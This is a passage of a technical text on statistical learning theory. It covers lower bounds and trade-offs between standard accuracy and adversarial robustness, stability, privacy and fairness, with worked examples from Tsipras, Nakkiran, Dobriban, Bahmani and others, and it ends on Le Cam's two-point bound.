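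A lower bound on the sum of two risks can hold even when the risks do not conflict. Suppose that one label in ten is wrong at random and the attack radius is 0. The standard and adversarial risks are then equal and at least 0.1, so their sum is at least 0.2 for every learner. *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2024) proves that the sum is always at least the probability that two independent labels for the same input differ. In this example that probability is 0.18, and it comes entirely from label noise.

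Subtracting each risk's own minimum solves this problem. If the two excess risks cannot both be near zero, no learner is nearly optimal at both tasks. The earlier bound of 0.736 nats on the sum of the capability and safety gaps has this form, because each gap could be zero on its own. Similarly, *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Jin and Yu, 2018) splits an algorithm's excess risk into its training error and a generalization error that its stability controls. The sum cannot fall below the minimax risk, so an algorithm that converges faster has to be less stable.

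Even a sound sum bound gives a poor idea of the price at any particular point. Take again the single prompt for which the task calls for two answers with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and safety calls for (0.1, 0.9). This case is small enough to calculate the whole curve:

| Capability gap allowed (nats) | Smallest possible safety gap | Safety gap that the sum bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.76 | 0.74 |
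| 0.037 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| 0.116 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 0.368 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The sum bound is exact only where the two gaps are equal. For a model that is perfect at the task, it guarantees less than half of the true safety gap. It also does not show that giving up only the first 0.037 nats on the task reduces the safety gap by 0.61.

### The constrained minimax risk

The constrained minimax risk is the same kind of curve for learners that have only a sample. In their 2026 work on classification under attack, Zhang and colleagues define it as

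$$\mathcal{R}_n(\varepsilon) = \inf_{A:\ \sup_{P}\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_0(A)] \le \varepsilon}\ \ \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{E}_r(A)],$$

where $\mathcal{E}_0(A)$ and $\mathcal{E}_r(A)$ are the excess standard and adversarial risks of the predictor that learner A builds from its n examples, and ε is the budget. To work it out, one would discard every learner whose expected excess standard risk exceeds ε on any distribution in the class, and then find the remaining learner with the lowest worst-case adversarial risk.

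A larger ε allows more learners, so the value never rises as ε grows. With no limit on ε, the value is the ordinary minimax adversarial risk. If ε is below the minimax standard risk, no learner qualifies.

The constrained minimax risk is the strongest of the three forms because the other two follow from it. Its value at an unlimited budget is the lower bound on one risk. For the sum, a learner whose worst-case excess standard risk is ε has a worst-case excess adversarial risk of at least $\mathcal{R}_n(\varepsilon)$, so the two add up to at least the smallest value of $\varepsilon + \mathcal{R}_n(\varepsilon)$. One sum does not determine the curve, as the table shows. Results that hold for nearly every distribution are stronger still, but they depend on the special structure of a problem. The two worst cases in the constrained minimax risk may occur on different distributions, so a high value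 does not imply that accuracy and robustness conflict on any single distribution.

A constraint only removes learners, so it can never lower the minimax risk. A constrained value slightly above the unconstrained one is weak evidence of a trade-off, especially since theorists usually know both only up to a constant factor. The usual test is whether the ratio of the constrained value to the unconstrained one grows without limit as n increases. When the budget is on standard risk, it should be a constant multiple of the minimax standard risk, so that the test applies to learners that are about as accurate as possible. Zhang and colleagues prove that the ratio grows this way for a range of attack radii.

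To pass the test, a proof must establish a lower bound on the constrained value and an upper bound on the value for learners free of the constraint.

Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, work out such a curve for fairness. They consider predicting a number for people from several groups. Their measure of unfairness, U(f), is how far the groups' distributions of predictions lie from a common centre. The budget is a fraction α of the unfairness of f*, the best predictor without any constraint. Any estimator that keeps to this budget with high probability has an excess risk on the order of at least

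$$\max\big\{\delta_n,\ (1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2\, U(f^*)\big\},$$

where $\delta_n$ is the rate without the constraint. For a linear model they also give an estimator that matches the bound.

If f* is unfair and α is less than 1, fairness passes the test, because $\delta_n$ goes to zero as the data grow and the second term does not. With few data, however, $\delta_n$ is the larger term and fairness adds at most a constant factor. The curve is steep near perfect fairness, so halving the unfairness adds less than 9% of the error that removing it entirely would add.

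### Stability and accuracy

Chakraborty and colleagues provide a good example of the whole approach. They set a budget for stability instead of a second risk, and find that the answer depends on the definition of stability and the class of distributions.

An estimator $\hat\theta$ takes a dataset D of n points, and possibly some random numbers ξ, and returns an estimate. It is worst-case stable with parameter β if replacing any one point in any dataset moves the estimate by at most β, averaged over ξ:

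$$\sup_{D \sim D'}\ \mathbb{E}_\xi\big\|\hat\theta(D;\xi)-\hat\theta(D';\xi)\big\| \le \beta,$$

where D ~ D′ means that the two datasets differ in one point. Average-case stability starts from n + 1 points and compares the estimate without point i to the estimate without point j. The average over all pairs must be at most β, whatever the points are:

$$\sup_{D}\ \frac{1}{(n+1)^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}_\xi\big\|\hat\theta(D^{\setminus i};\xi)-\hat\theta(D^{\setminus j};\xi)\big\| \le \beta.$$

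A single influential point can violate the worst-case condition and barely affect the average. In both definitions a smaller β is stricter. The constrained minimax risk is

$$R_n(\beta) = \inf_{\hat\theta\ \text{is}\ \beta\text{-stable}}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}\big\|\hat\theta-\theta(P)\big\|^2,$$

where θ(P) is the true value, such as the mean of P.

Chakraborty and colleagues distinguish two shapes of curve. In a sharp transition, β has a threshold. Above it, some stable estimator still achieves the unconstrained rate, up to logarithmic factors. Below it, the best stable estimator is no better, up to a constant, than one that ignores the data. In a gradual transition, there is a wide range of β in which a designer can gain stability by giving up some accuracy.

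The trade-off between stability and risk has a sharp transition when the task is to estimate the mean of a bounded distribution. Suppose every data point lies within distance r of zero. The sample mean has a risk on the order of r²/n, and replacing one point moves it by at most 2r/n, so requiring stability does not increase the order of the risk when β is at least 2r/n. When β is at most r/(10n), the risk is on the order of r², the same order as always answering zero.

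The lower bound has a short explanation in one dimension. If every data point is r, the mean is r, and if every point is −r, the mean is −r. Replacing the n points one at a time turns the first dataset into the second, and each replacement moves a worst-case-stable estimate by at most β. The two estimates are therefore at most nβ apart, but the true means are 2r apart, so at least one estimate is off by r − nβ/2 or more. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that no further loss is necessary. For β up to 2r/n, their exact formula simplifies to

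$$R_n(\beta)=\max\Big\{\big(r-\tfrac{n\beta}{2}\big)^2,\ \frac{r^2}{(\sqrt n+1)^2}\Big\},$$

and the sample mean times a suitable factor below 1 achieves it.

With r = 1 and n = 100, halving β from 0.02 to 0.01 raises the risk about 30-fold, from 0.008 to 0.25. With n = 10,000, halving β from 0.0002 to 0.0001 raises the risk about 2,550-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.25. The ratio keeps growing with n, as the test requires.

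Heavy-tailed distributions, which occasionally produce very large values, behave differently. Here the class contains every distribution for which the average of $\|X\|^k$ is at most $r^k$. For k of 2 or more, the unconstrained rate is again r²/n. Under worst-case stability it becomes

$$R_n(\beta) \asymp \min\Big\{\frac{r^{2k}}{(n\beta)^{2(k-1)}},\ r^2\Big\}+\frac{r^2}{n},$$

where ≍ means equal up to constants. One estimator that achieves this rate sets every data point larger than nβ/2 to zero and averages the results. No single point can then move the average by more than β. Ignoring large values introduces a bias, and the first term is the square of that bias. A stricter β means ignoring more of the data, so accuracy declines gradually.

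Under average-case stability, the transition for the same distributions is sharp. An estimator does not have to cut off every large value, because a lone outlier can have a large influence as long as most points have little. For k ≥ 2, the estimator that Chakraborty and colleagues propose shrinks the sample mean only when the data points are large in total or β is below the free level. The table compares the two classes, with k = 2 for the heavy-tailed one.

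| Distributions | Stability | Unconstrained rate possible | Only trivial accuracy possible | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | Worst-case | β ≥ 2r/n | β ≤ r/(10n) | Sharp |
| Bounded | Average-case | β ≥ 2r/n | β ≤ r/(10n) | Sharp |
| Heavy-tailed | Worst-case | β of order r/√n or more | β of order r/n or less | Gradual |
| Heavy-tailed | Average-case | β ≥ 24r/n | β ≤ r/(10n) | Sharp |

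For example, when r = 1, n = 10,000 and β = 0.001, requiring worst-case stability does not increase the risk for bounded data. For heavy-tailed data, it raises the risk from about 0.0001 to about 0.01, up to constants, still far below the trivial risk of 1. Whether stability reduces accuracy at this β therefore depends on the class of distributions and the definition of stability.

Chakraborty and colleagues write that below a sharp threshold "there is no trade-off", because no useful estimator remains. The ratio test would still show a conflict below the threshold. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they call for different decisions. A designer facing a gradual curve can look for a compromise, while one facing a sharp threshold should stay above it or give up on the task. A theorem about one value of the budget doesn't show which of the two a designer faces.

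### Privacy, communication and computation

Other researchers had already studied privacy, communication and computation in this way. *The Cost of Privacy in Generalized Linear Models* (2020) defines the cost of privacy as the minimax risk over differentially private algorithms minus the minimax risk over all algorithms. *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016) gives matching bounds for a stricter setting, where people do not trust even the statistician who collects their data.

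Local privacy often fails the ratio test. In many problems of estimating a single number, according to *Functional Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), it only reduces the effective sample size from n to nα², where a smaller α means more privacy. For a fixed α, a risk of order 1/n then rises by the constant factor 1/α². This factor is 100 at α = 0.1, so a constraint can fail the test and still raise the risk considerably. But when the number being estimated is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is, the risk under local privacy contains an extra factor of log²(nα²), which no estimator or privacy mechanism can remove.

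Limits on communication can have little effect on the number of samples needed. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) studies how to decide which of two known distributions produced the data when each message can take only a few values. If n* samples are enough without this limit, on the order of n* log n* are enough with it. Han (2021) explains in a lecture that the learner in such problems chooses both how to encode the data and how to use the messages, so the infimum is taken over both. For computation, *Constrained and Localized Forms of Statistical Minimax Theory* (2016) treats the number of bits available for storing an estimate as the budget.

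A curve for one constraint can also give bounds for another. Adding random noise of scale β/ε to a β-worst-case-stable estimate of a single number makes it differentially private with parameter ε. This adds 2β²/ε² to the error, so any upper bound on the risk of stable estimators gives one for private estimators. Chakraborty and colleagues find that this conversion gives the right rates for bounded and heavy-tailed means. The opposite conversion, from private estimators to stable ones, is much looser. For a bounded mean with ε = 2/n, it gives a lower bound of order r²/n on the private risk, which is actually of order r².

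### A template for the theorem

A trade-off theorem can take the following form, with the slots in italics:

> For every learner in *the set of learners*, given *the information and computing power*, if *the budgeted quantity* is at most ε for every distribution in *the class*, then *the other risk*, relative to *its benchmark*, is at least *L(n, ε)* for *some, most or all* distributions in the class. Without the budget, some learner with the same resources keeps that risk below *U(n)* for every distribution in the class. The ratio L(n, ε)/U(n) grows without limit as n increases.

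The result for heavy-tailed means with k = 2 fills the slots like this:

| Slot | Heavy-tailed mean under worst-case stability |
|---|---|
| Set of learners | All estimators, including randomized ones |
| Information and computing power | n independent data points, unlimited computing time |
| Budgeted quantity | Largest effect of replacing one data point, at most β (here β plays the part of ε and needs no benchmark) |
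| Class | Distributions for which the average of ‖X‖² is at most r² |
| Other risk | Mean squared error |
| Benchmark | Zero, the error of someone who knows the distribution |
| L | A constant times min{r⁴/(nβ)², r²} |
| Some, most or all | Some distribution, which may depend on the estimator |
| U | r²/n, which the sample mean achieves |
| Growth of L/U | Proportional to n when β = 2r/n |

A proposed theorem of the "some" kind is false if at least one learner meets the budget and keeps the other risk below L(n, ε) on every distribution in the class.

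## Checking whether the conflict remains with unlimited data

The best place to start a proof is the case of unlimited data, where the result does not depend on a finite sample. The conflict remains in this case if no single predictor comes close to both the lowest standard risk and the lowest adversarial risk on the distribution P.

If no predictor minimizes both error and risk, neither more data nor a better algorithm can remove the conflict, because every learner has to return some predictor. If one predictor does minimize both, any conflict must come from a shortage of data or computing time, or from restrictions on the learner. Such a conflict needs a different proof and may have a remedy, such as collecting more data.

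By this check, the conflict remains with unlimited data for the striped distribution but not for the single threshold. Both examples have only one input feature, though, while real inputs have thousands.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten categories, to withstand changes of up to 8/255 in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 41.9%, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 92.2% to 79.6%. To explain this loss, they constructed a simple distribution on which any predictor must suffer such a loss.

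The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

$$X_1 = \begin{cases} +Y & \text{with probability } p \\ -Y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad X_2, \dots, X_{d+1} \sim N(\eta Y, 1).$$

Here N(m, 1) is the normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, and the weak features X₂ to X_{d+1} are independent given the label. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong feature X₁ matches the label 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature matches it only about 51% of the time, but the sign of the average of all 10,000 matches it 99.87% of the time.

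The attacker may change every feature by up to r, where r is at least 2η, or 0.06. Subtracting 2ηY from each weak feature changes its distribution from N(ηY, 1) to N(−ηY, 1), which is its distribution under the opposite label. After this attack, the rule that averages the weak features is right only 0.13% of the time. The strong feature is always −1 or +1, so an attack with r below 1 cannot change its sign. A rule that copies this sign is right 95% of the time, with or without such an attack.

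Tsipras and colleagues prove that no predictor can combine the advantages of these two rules. Any predictor with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy, meaning one minus its adversarial risk, of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

The proof compares ordinary inputs with inputs that the attacker has altered in the way just described:

| Labels that the features point to | Ordinary inputs | Attacked inputs |
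|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak features point to the same label | Probability p; that label is correct | Probability 1 − p; that label is wrong |
| Strong and weak features point to different labels | Probability 1 − p; the weak features are right | Probability p; the strong feature is right |

Within each row, ordinary and attacked inputs have the same distribution, so the predictor cannot tell them apart. But the correct answers are opposite, so every mistake on an ordinary input corresponds to a correct answer on an attacked one. Let a be the predictor's error rate on ordinary inputs in the top row and b its error rate in the bottom row. Then

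$$\text{standard risk} = pa + (1-p)b, \qquad \text{robust accuracy} \le (1-p)a + pb.$$

The second relation is an inequality because a better attack might do more damage. Since p is at least one half, each term on the right side of this inequality is at most p/(1 − p) times the matching term of the standard risk, which proves the theorem.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A predictor with 99% standard accuracy has δ = 0.01, so its robust accuracy is at most 19%. The limit rises to 76% at 96% standard accuracy and to 95% at 95% standard accuracy. The strong-feature rule reaches this last limit.

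In terms of risk, the theorem gives $R_r \ge 1 - 19R_0$. Adversarial risk is never below standard risk, so $R_r$ is at least 0.05 for every predictor. Limiting the standard risk to 0.01 raises the lowest possible adversarial risk from 0.05 to at least 0.81. The inequality is linear, so it also holds for a learner's average risks over random samples of any size.

The theorem requires an imperfect strong feature, because if p were 1, copying that feature's sign would reduce both kinds of risk to zero. The theorem also assumes that the original label is still correct after the attack has made the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. This assumption is defensible here because a change of 0.06 is tiny compared with each weak feature's standard deviation of 1.

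### Simple predictors and hidden variables

A small change to the distribution removes the conflict for all but simple predictors. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses d independent features, each equal to Y with probability 0.51 and to −Y with probability 0.49. The attacker may change each feature by up to 0.5.

For large d, the sign of the sum of the features is almost always the correct label. But the features average only 0.02 in the direction of the label, so the attacker can easily reverse the sign of the sum. Nakkiran proves that every linear predictor, meaning one that takes the sign of a weighted sum, has an adversarial risk above some fixed positive number. Among linear predictors that add up a subset of the features, larger subsets give more accuracy and less robustness. But rounding each feature to −1 or +1, whichever is closer, completely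 removes the attacker's changes, so a majority vote of the rounded features has almost no standard or adversarial risk.

Robust prediction can also require far more computation than accurate prediction. In another of Nakkiran's examples, the input contains a string of bits z and one extra number that encodes the label g(z) very faintly. An accurate predictor can read the extra number, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust predictor has to compute g from z. Nakkiran chooses a g that takes exponential time to compute. A predictor with unlimited computing time can be perfectly accurate and robust.

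These examples show that a conflict in current networks does not prove that the task itself contains one. They do not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, because it covers every predictor. Rounding does not help on their distribution, because a normally distributed feature can take any value and an attacked value cannot be told apart from an original one.

Nakkiran does not show that today's image classifiers are too simple. He assumes that robust image classifiers exist because people seem to recognize images robustly. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore fragile features that machines use.

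Another reply concerns the noise. On the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, each of the 10,000 weak features has its own independent noise, whereas a few hidden variables might generate most of the variation in real data. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, study inputs of the form X = φ(WZ). Z is a short list of hidden variables, W is a matrix that spreads them over d features, and φ is an increasing function that acts on each feature separately. For two models of how the label depends on Z, they prove that the conflict disappears as d grows if W stretches every direction of Z by much more than

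$$r\,d^{\,1/2-1/q}.$$

The number q specifies how distance is measured for the attack radius. It is 2 for straight-line distance and infinite when the limit applies to each feature separately. Under this condition, the adversarial risk of the best standard predictor approaches its standard risk, so this predictor is nearly optimal for both.

Suppose, for example, that W copies one hidden variable into all d features, which stretches that variable by a factor of √d. An attack of straight-line length r can move the average of the features by at most r/√d, which approaches zero as d grows. But an attack that adds r to every feature moves the average by r for any d.

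A large number of features does not by itself create a conflict. Whether hidden structure helps depends on how far the attack can move the hidden variables, and the result does not guarantee protection against an attack that moves them substantially.

### Classes of unequal size

A conflict can also arise without a distinction between strong and weak features. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions with means μ and −μ and variance 1 in every direction. An attacker can move each input a straight-line distance of at most r, the attack radius, which is smaller than the length m of μ. A fraction π of the inputs has label +1.

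Only an input's position along the line through the two means matters. The best standard predictor answers +1 above one threshold on this line, and the best robust predictor answers +1 above another:

$$c_{\text{standard}} = \frac{q}{2m}, \qquad c_{\text{robust}} = \frac{q}{2(m-r)}, \qquad q = \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

If the classes are equally common, q is 0 and the two predictors are the same. Otherwise the robust threshold lies further towards the rarer class.

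The attack effectively moves the two means towards each other by r, which makes the classes harder to tell apart. The input then gives weaker evidence, so the better guess leans further towards the more common class.

Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with m = 1, π = 0.2 and r = 0.5. Their formulas give the following risks:

| Rule | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69, best standard | 0.112 | 0.208 |
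| Threshold 1.00 | 0.118 | 0.192 |
| Threshold 1.39, best robust | 0.137 | 0.186 |
| Always predict the common class | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Raising the threshold slightly from the value that minimizes standard risk protects twice as many inputs of the common class from attack as it exposes in the rarer class. Standard risk barely changes at first, because it starts at its minimum. A threshold of 1.00 therefore gives about three quarters of the possible reduction in adversarial risk, with a quarter of the increase in standard risk that the full reduction would bring. The conflict is real but much milder than on the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues.

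Dobriban and colleagues prove that no predictor, however complicated, can do better than every threshold, so the table's conclusion does not depend on considering only thresholds. Among all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when the region expands by r in every direction. Replacing a predictor's error region for each class with a half-space of the same probability therefore cannot increase its adversarial risk. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, shows that the two half-spaces can be combined into a single threshold rule whose risks are both no higher than the original predictor's.

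Even when classes are equally common, the conflict can remain if the attack measures distance differently from the way the data spread out. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) analyses equally common, normally distributed classes under attacks that can change each feature by at most r. If the variance is 1 in every direction, such an attack can erase every feature whose mean is no larger than r.

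Suppose one feature has mean 2Y, a hundred others have mean 0.2Y, and r is 0.2. The best standard predictor uses all the features and has a standard risk of 0.002 and an adversarial risk of 0.102. The best robust predictor uses only the large feature and has a standard risk of 0.023 and an adversarial risk of 0.036.

### How far the best robust predictor moves

In the example with unequal classes, the conflict shrinks quickly as the attack radius r decreases. Reducing r from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the extra standard risk from using the best robust threshold from 0.025 to about 0.0001. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove a general result of this kind for two classes and predictors of any shape in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*.

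The paper measures the Hausdorff distance between the region where the best standard predictor answers 1 and the region where the best robust predictor does. This is the furthest that any point of one region lies from the other region. Within any bounded part of the input space, the distance is at most a constant times r if the standard predictor's boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √r if the boundary may have corners.

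The square root comes from the corners. Cutting off a corner to a depth h shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to h, which reduces attack errors by an amount proportional to rh. It also misclassifies the inputs in the corner, which adds errors in proportion to h³, because the corner's area is proportional to h² and the two labels are almost equally likely so close to the boundary. The two effects balance when h is about √r. Morris and colleagues use this heuristic calculation to argue that nobody can improve the rate.

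The distance the boundary shifts limits how much the standard risk can increase. Near the boundary, the added risk from a wrong answer is at most proportional to the distance from the boundary. A shift of h therefore increases the standard risk in the bounded region by at most an amount proportional to h², where h is of order r² for a smooth boundary and of order r for one with corners.

The result sets an upper limit on the conflict but does not rule it out. It also requires each class to have a continuous density, and the difference between the two densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues does not qualify because its strong feature takes only two values. Even for distributions that qualify, the constants in the limit depend on the distribution and the number of features, so the limit may be too high to matter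 at a realistic attack radius.

Morris and colleagues describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a statement about linear classifiers and contrast it with their own result for flexible ones. That description is wrong because the proof above applies to any predictor. The two results are compatible because they concern different distributions and different ranges of r.

### Bahmani's inequality

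The conflicts so far come from particular distributions. Bahmani looks for a common cause and finds it in sharpness, meaning how much a small change in the input can change the prediction. For the 0–1 loss, a suitable measure is the boundary exposure, the probability that an input lies close enough to a change of predicted label for an attack to flip it:

$$B_r(f) = P\{f(x') \neq f(X) \text{ for some } x' \text{ with } \|x'-X\| \le r\}.$$

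Bahmani proves that every predictor satisfies

$$R_0(f) + R_r(f) \ge B_r(f).$$

The proof compares three points: the label Y, the prediction f(X) on the original input and the prediction f(x′) on the altered one. If the two predictions differ, they cannot both equal Y, so

$$\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \neq Y\} + \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq Y\} \ge \mathbf{1}\{f(X) \neq f(x')\}.$$

Choosing the most damaging x′ for each input and averaging over inputs gives the inequality. The same idea works for half the squared error, where the sum of the risks is at least one sixth of the average, over inputs, of the largest squared change in the prediction. Bahmani proves a similar bound for predictors that output probabilities.

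We can strengthen the result with the 0–1 loss. The attacker may also leave the input unchanged, so it can present whichever of the two points $f$ misclassifies. The adversarial risk alone is therefore at least $B_r(f)$.

Each inequality relates a predictor's risks only to that predictor's own sharpness, so neither establishes a trade-off by itself. Proving a conflict also requires showing that every predictor within the standard-risk budget is sharp, and exhibiting a predictor outside the budget with a much lower adversarial risk.

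The single threshold shows why the extra predictor is necessary. The correct rule's boundary exposure and adversarial risk are both 0.1, but no rule has a lower adversarial risk, so there is no conflict.

The striped distribution, with stripes as wide as the attack radius of 0.05, meets both requirements. For any input at least 0.05 from the ends of the interval, the range the attacker can reach contains equal lengths of both labels. A constant prediction over this range would be wrong on a total length of 0.05. If a predictor's standard risk is below 0.05, the attacker can therefore flip its prediction on every one of these inputs.

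Near the ends of the interval, the predictor can protect inputs only by making errors over at least the same total length. Its boundary exposure, and hence its adversarial risk, is at least $1 - R_0(f)$. Any rule with a standard risk below 0.05 therefore has an adversarial risk above 0.95, which is more than 0.45 higher than a constant rule's adversarial risk of 0.5.

Bahmani works out the sharpness requirement for regression. Suppose Y is a weighted sum of uncorrelated features, each with variance 1, plus noise of variance σ². Call the weights θ*, and suppose an attacker can move the features by a straight-line distance of at most r. The attacker can then change the prediction of a linear predictor with weights θ by up to r‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. An accurate predictor needs weights close to θ*. If the noise is small compared with the signal and r is much larger than σ/‖θ*‖, no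 linear predictor can keep its adversarial risk within a constant factor of σ².

This limits the adversarial risk, but we still need a predictor that does better under attack. If the features and noise are normally distributed, we can get one by shrinking the weights θ* slightly. Shrinking them by a small fraction s raises the standard risk in proportion to s² but weakens the attack in proportion to s. The best standard predictor and the best robust predictor therefore differ for every positive attack radius, although the difference may be small.

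### The lowest adversarial risk that any predictor can reach

Proving a conflict also requires knowing how low the adversarial risk could be without a budget. For the single threshold, pairing inputs with different labels showed that the minimum is exactly 0.1. Bhagoji and colleagues extend this argument to any distribution with two equally common classes.

The attacker can move two inputs to the same point if they lie within 2r of each other, so the best lower bound comes from pairing the whole of one class with the whole of the other so that as many pairs as possible are this close. This is a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Let a pair cost 0 if its members are within 2r of each other and 1 otherwise, and let $C_r$ be the lowest possible average cost. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that

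$$\min_f R_r(f) = \frac{1 - C_r}{2}.$$

The pairing shows that no predictor can do better, and a duality argument shows that some predictor achieves this minimum. In the threshold example, one fifth of each class can have a partner within 2r, so $C_r$ is 0.8 and the minimum is 0.1.

The formula concerns only adversarial risk. Proving a conflict also requires showing that every predictor with low standard risk has adversarial risk well above the minimum.

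Bhagoji and colleagues also computed the minimum adversarial risk for 2,000 images from each of two classes in several datasets, using straight-line distance. Robustly trained networks had a higher risk than this minimum, and the gap widened as the attack radius grew, so better predictors may exist. But a predictor tailored to these 4,000 images can do better on them than any predictor does on the whole distribution, so on average the calculation underestimates the true minimum.

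Earlier work applied this approach to several classes with the 0–1 loss. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends it to the losses that engineers use in training, including cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that a predictor gives to the correct label.

An input's guaranteed probability is the lowest probability that an attack can force the predictor to give to the correct label. If the attacker can move several inputs, each from a different class, to the same point, their guaranteed probabilities can add up to at most 1, because the predictor's probabilities at that point add up to 1. Minimizing the average loss subject to all such limits gives the lowest adversarial risk that any predictor can reach. For example, if two equally common inputs with different labels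 can reach the same point, the best guarantee is one half for each, and the loss is ln 2. Leaving out the limits that involve many classes makes the calculation faster and still gives a valid lower bound, though perhaps a looser one. Like the two-class formula, this method does not measure standard risk.

### Are real image classes far enough apart?

If inputs from different classes are always more than 2r apart, an attacker who can move each input by at most r cannot move two of them to the same point. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) shows that no conflict can then exist with unlimited data. The paper's predictor chooses the class that has the closest possible input. An attacked input is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction stays correct and both risks are zero.

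They then measured the distances in four image datasets, taking the largest change in any single pixel value as the distance:

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes, training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
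| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. All the distances are more than twice the attack radius. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict is not inherent in these tasks and attribute the lost accuracy to current training methods. In their experiments, robustly trained networks did much better on training images than on new ones. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods.

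The theorem about separated classes is correct, and it refutes any claim that accuracy and robustness conflict on every distribution. It does not contradict the result of Tsipras and colleagues, because the classes in their example overlap. Whether the theorem applies to real images depends on the distances between all possible images of different classes, and Yang and colleagues measured only the images in the datasets. They acknowledge this, but argue that images close to another class must at least be rare.

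The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues shows that such measurements can establish little. With 10,000 weak features and an attack radius of 0.06, the separation test requires the classes to be more than 0.12 apart. In a sample of 60,000 inputs, every two inputs with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in at least one feature, which is 25 times the required distance. Yet no predictor can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust on this distribution. The sample would pass the test because inputs with thousands of noisy features are nearly always far apart, whether or not their classes overlap.

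Even if the classes are separate, a learner with limited data may be unable to find a robust predictor. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of distributions that each have a perfectly robust predictor. One learner achieves perfect standard accuracy on all of them, but every learner's robust accuracy, averaged over the family and over samples, is below 51%.

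## Lower bounds from two hypotheses

When data are limited, the simplest way to prove a lower bound is to find two distributions that produce similar data but require different answers. A learner that cannot tell them apart must do badly on at least one. The lower bound for the threshold problem used this idea. To apply it to other problems, we need a measure of how similar two distributions of data are.

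### Three measures of similarity

Let P and Q be two possible distributions of a whole dataset, with probability densities p and q. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)| = 1-\int \min(p,q).$$

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions P and Q is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose someone sees a dataset and has to guess which distribution produced it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the probability of guessing Q when the truth is P plus the probability of guessing P when the truth is Q is at least 1 − TV for any method of guessing. Always guessing whichever distribution gives the dataset the higher density reaches that minimum.

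The total variation distance between two large datasets rarely has a simple formula. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under P of ln(p/q), is easier to work with because n independent observations have n times the divergence of one. Rigollet and Hütter prove that the total variation distance is at most the square root of this divergence, so datasets with a small divergence are hard to tell apart.

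The chi-square divergence is the average squared relative difference between the densities:

$$\chi^2(P,Q) = \int q\Big(\frac{p}{q}-1\Big)^2 = \int \frac{p^2}{q} - 1.$$

For n independent observations, 1 + χ² is the nth power of its value for one observation. TV is at most half the square root of χ².

The table gives all three for 100 observations from normal distributions with variance 1. Δ is the distance between the two means, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

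| Measure | Formula | Δ = 0.1 | Δ = 0.2 | Δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 2Φ(√n Δ/2) − 1 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Kullback–Leibler | nΔ²/2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Chi-square | exp(nΔ²) − 1 | 1.7 | 53.6 | 8,102 |

The last two measures are infinite if P can produce data that Q cannot. This happens in the threshold problem, where the labels contain no noise, so only total variation is useful there.

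### Le Cam's two-point bound

The basic two-point bound bears the name of the statistician Lucien Le Cam. Let $L_0$ be the loss of a learner's answer if the true distribution is $P_0$, and $L_1$ its loss if the truth is $P_1$. Suppose that no answer is good in both cases, so that $L_0 + L_1$ is at least some number s whatever the learner answers. The learner's two risks then satisfy

$$R_0 + R_1 = \int (L_0\,p_0 + L_1\,p_1) \ \ge\ \int (L_0+L_1)\min(p_0,p_1)\ \ge\ s\,\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0,P_1)\big).$$

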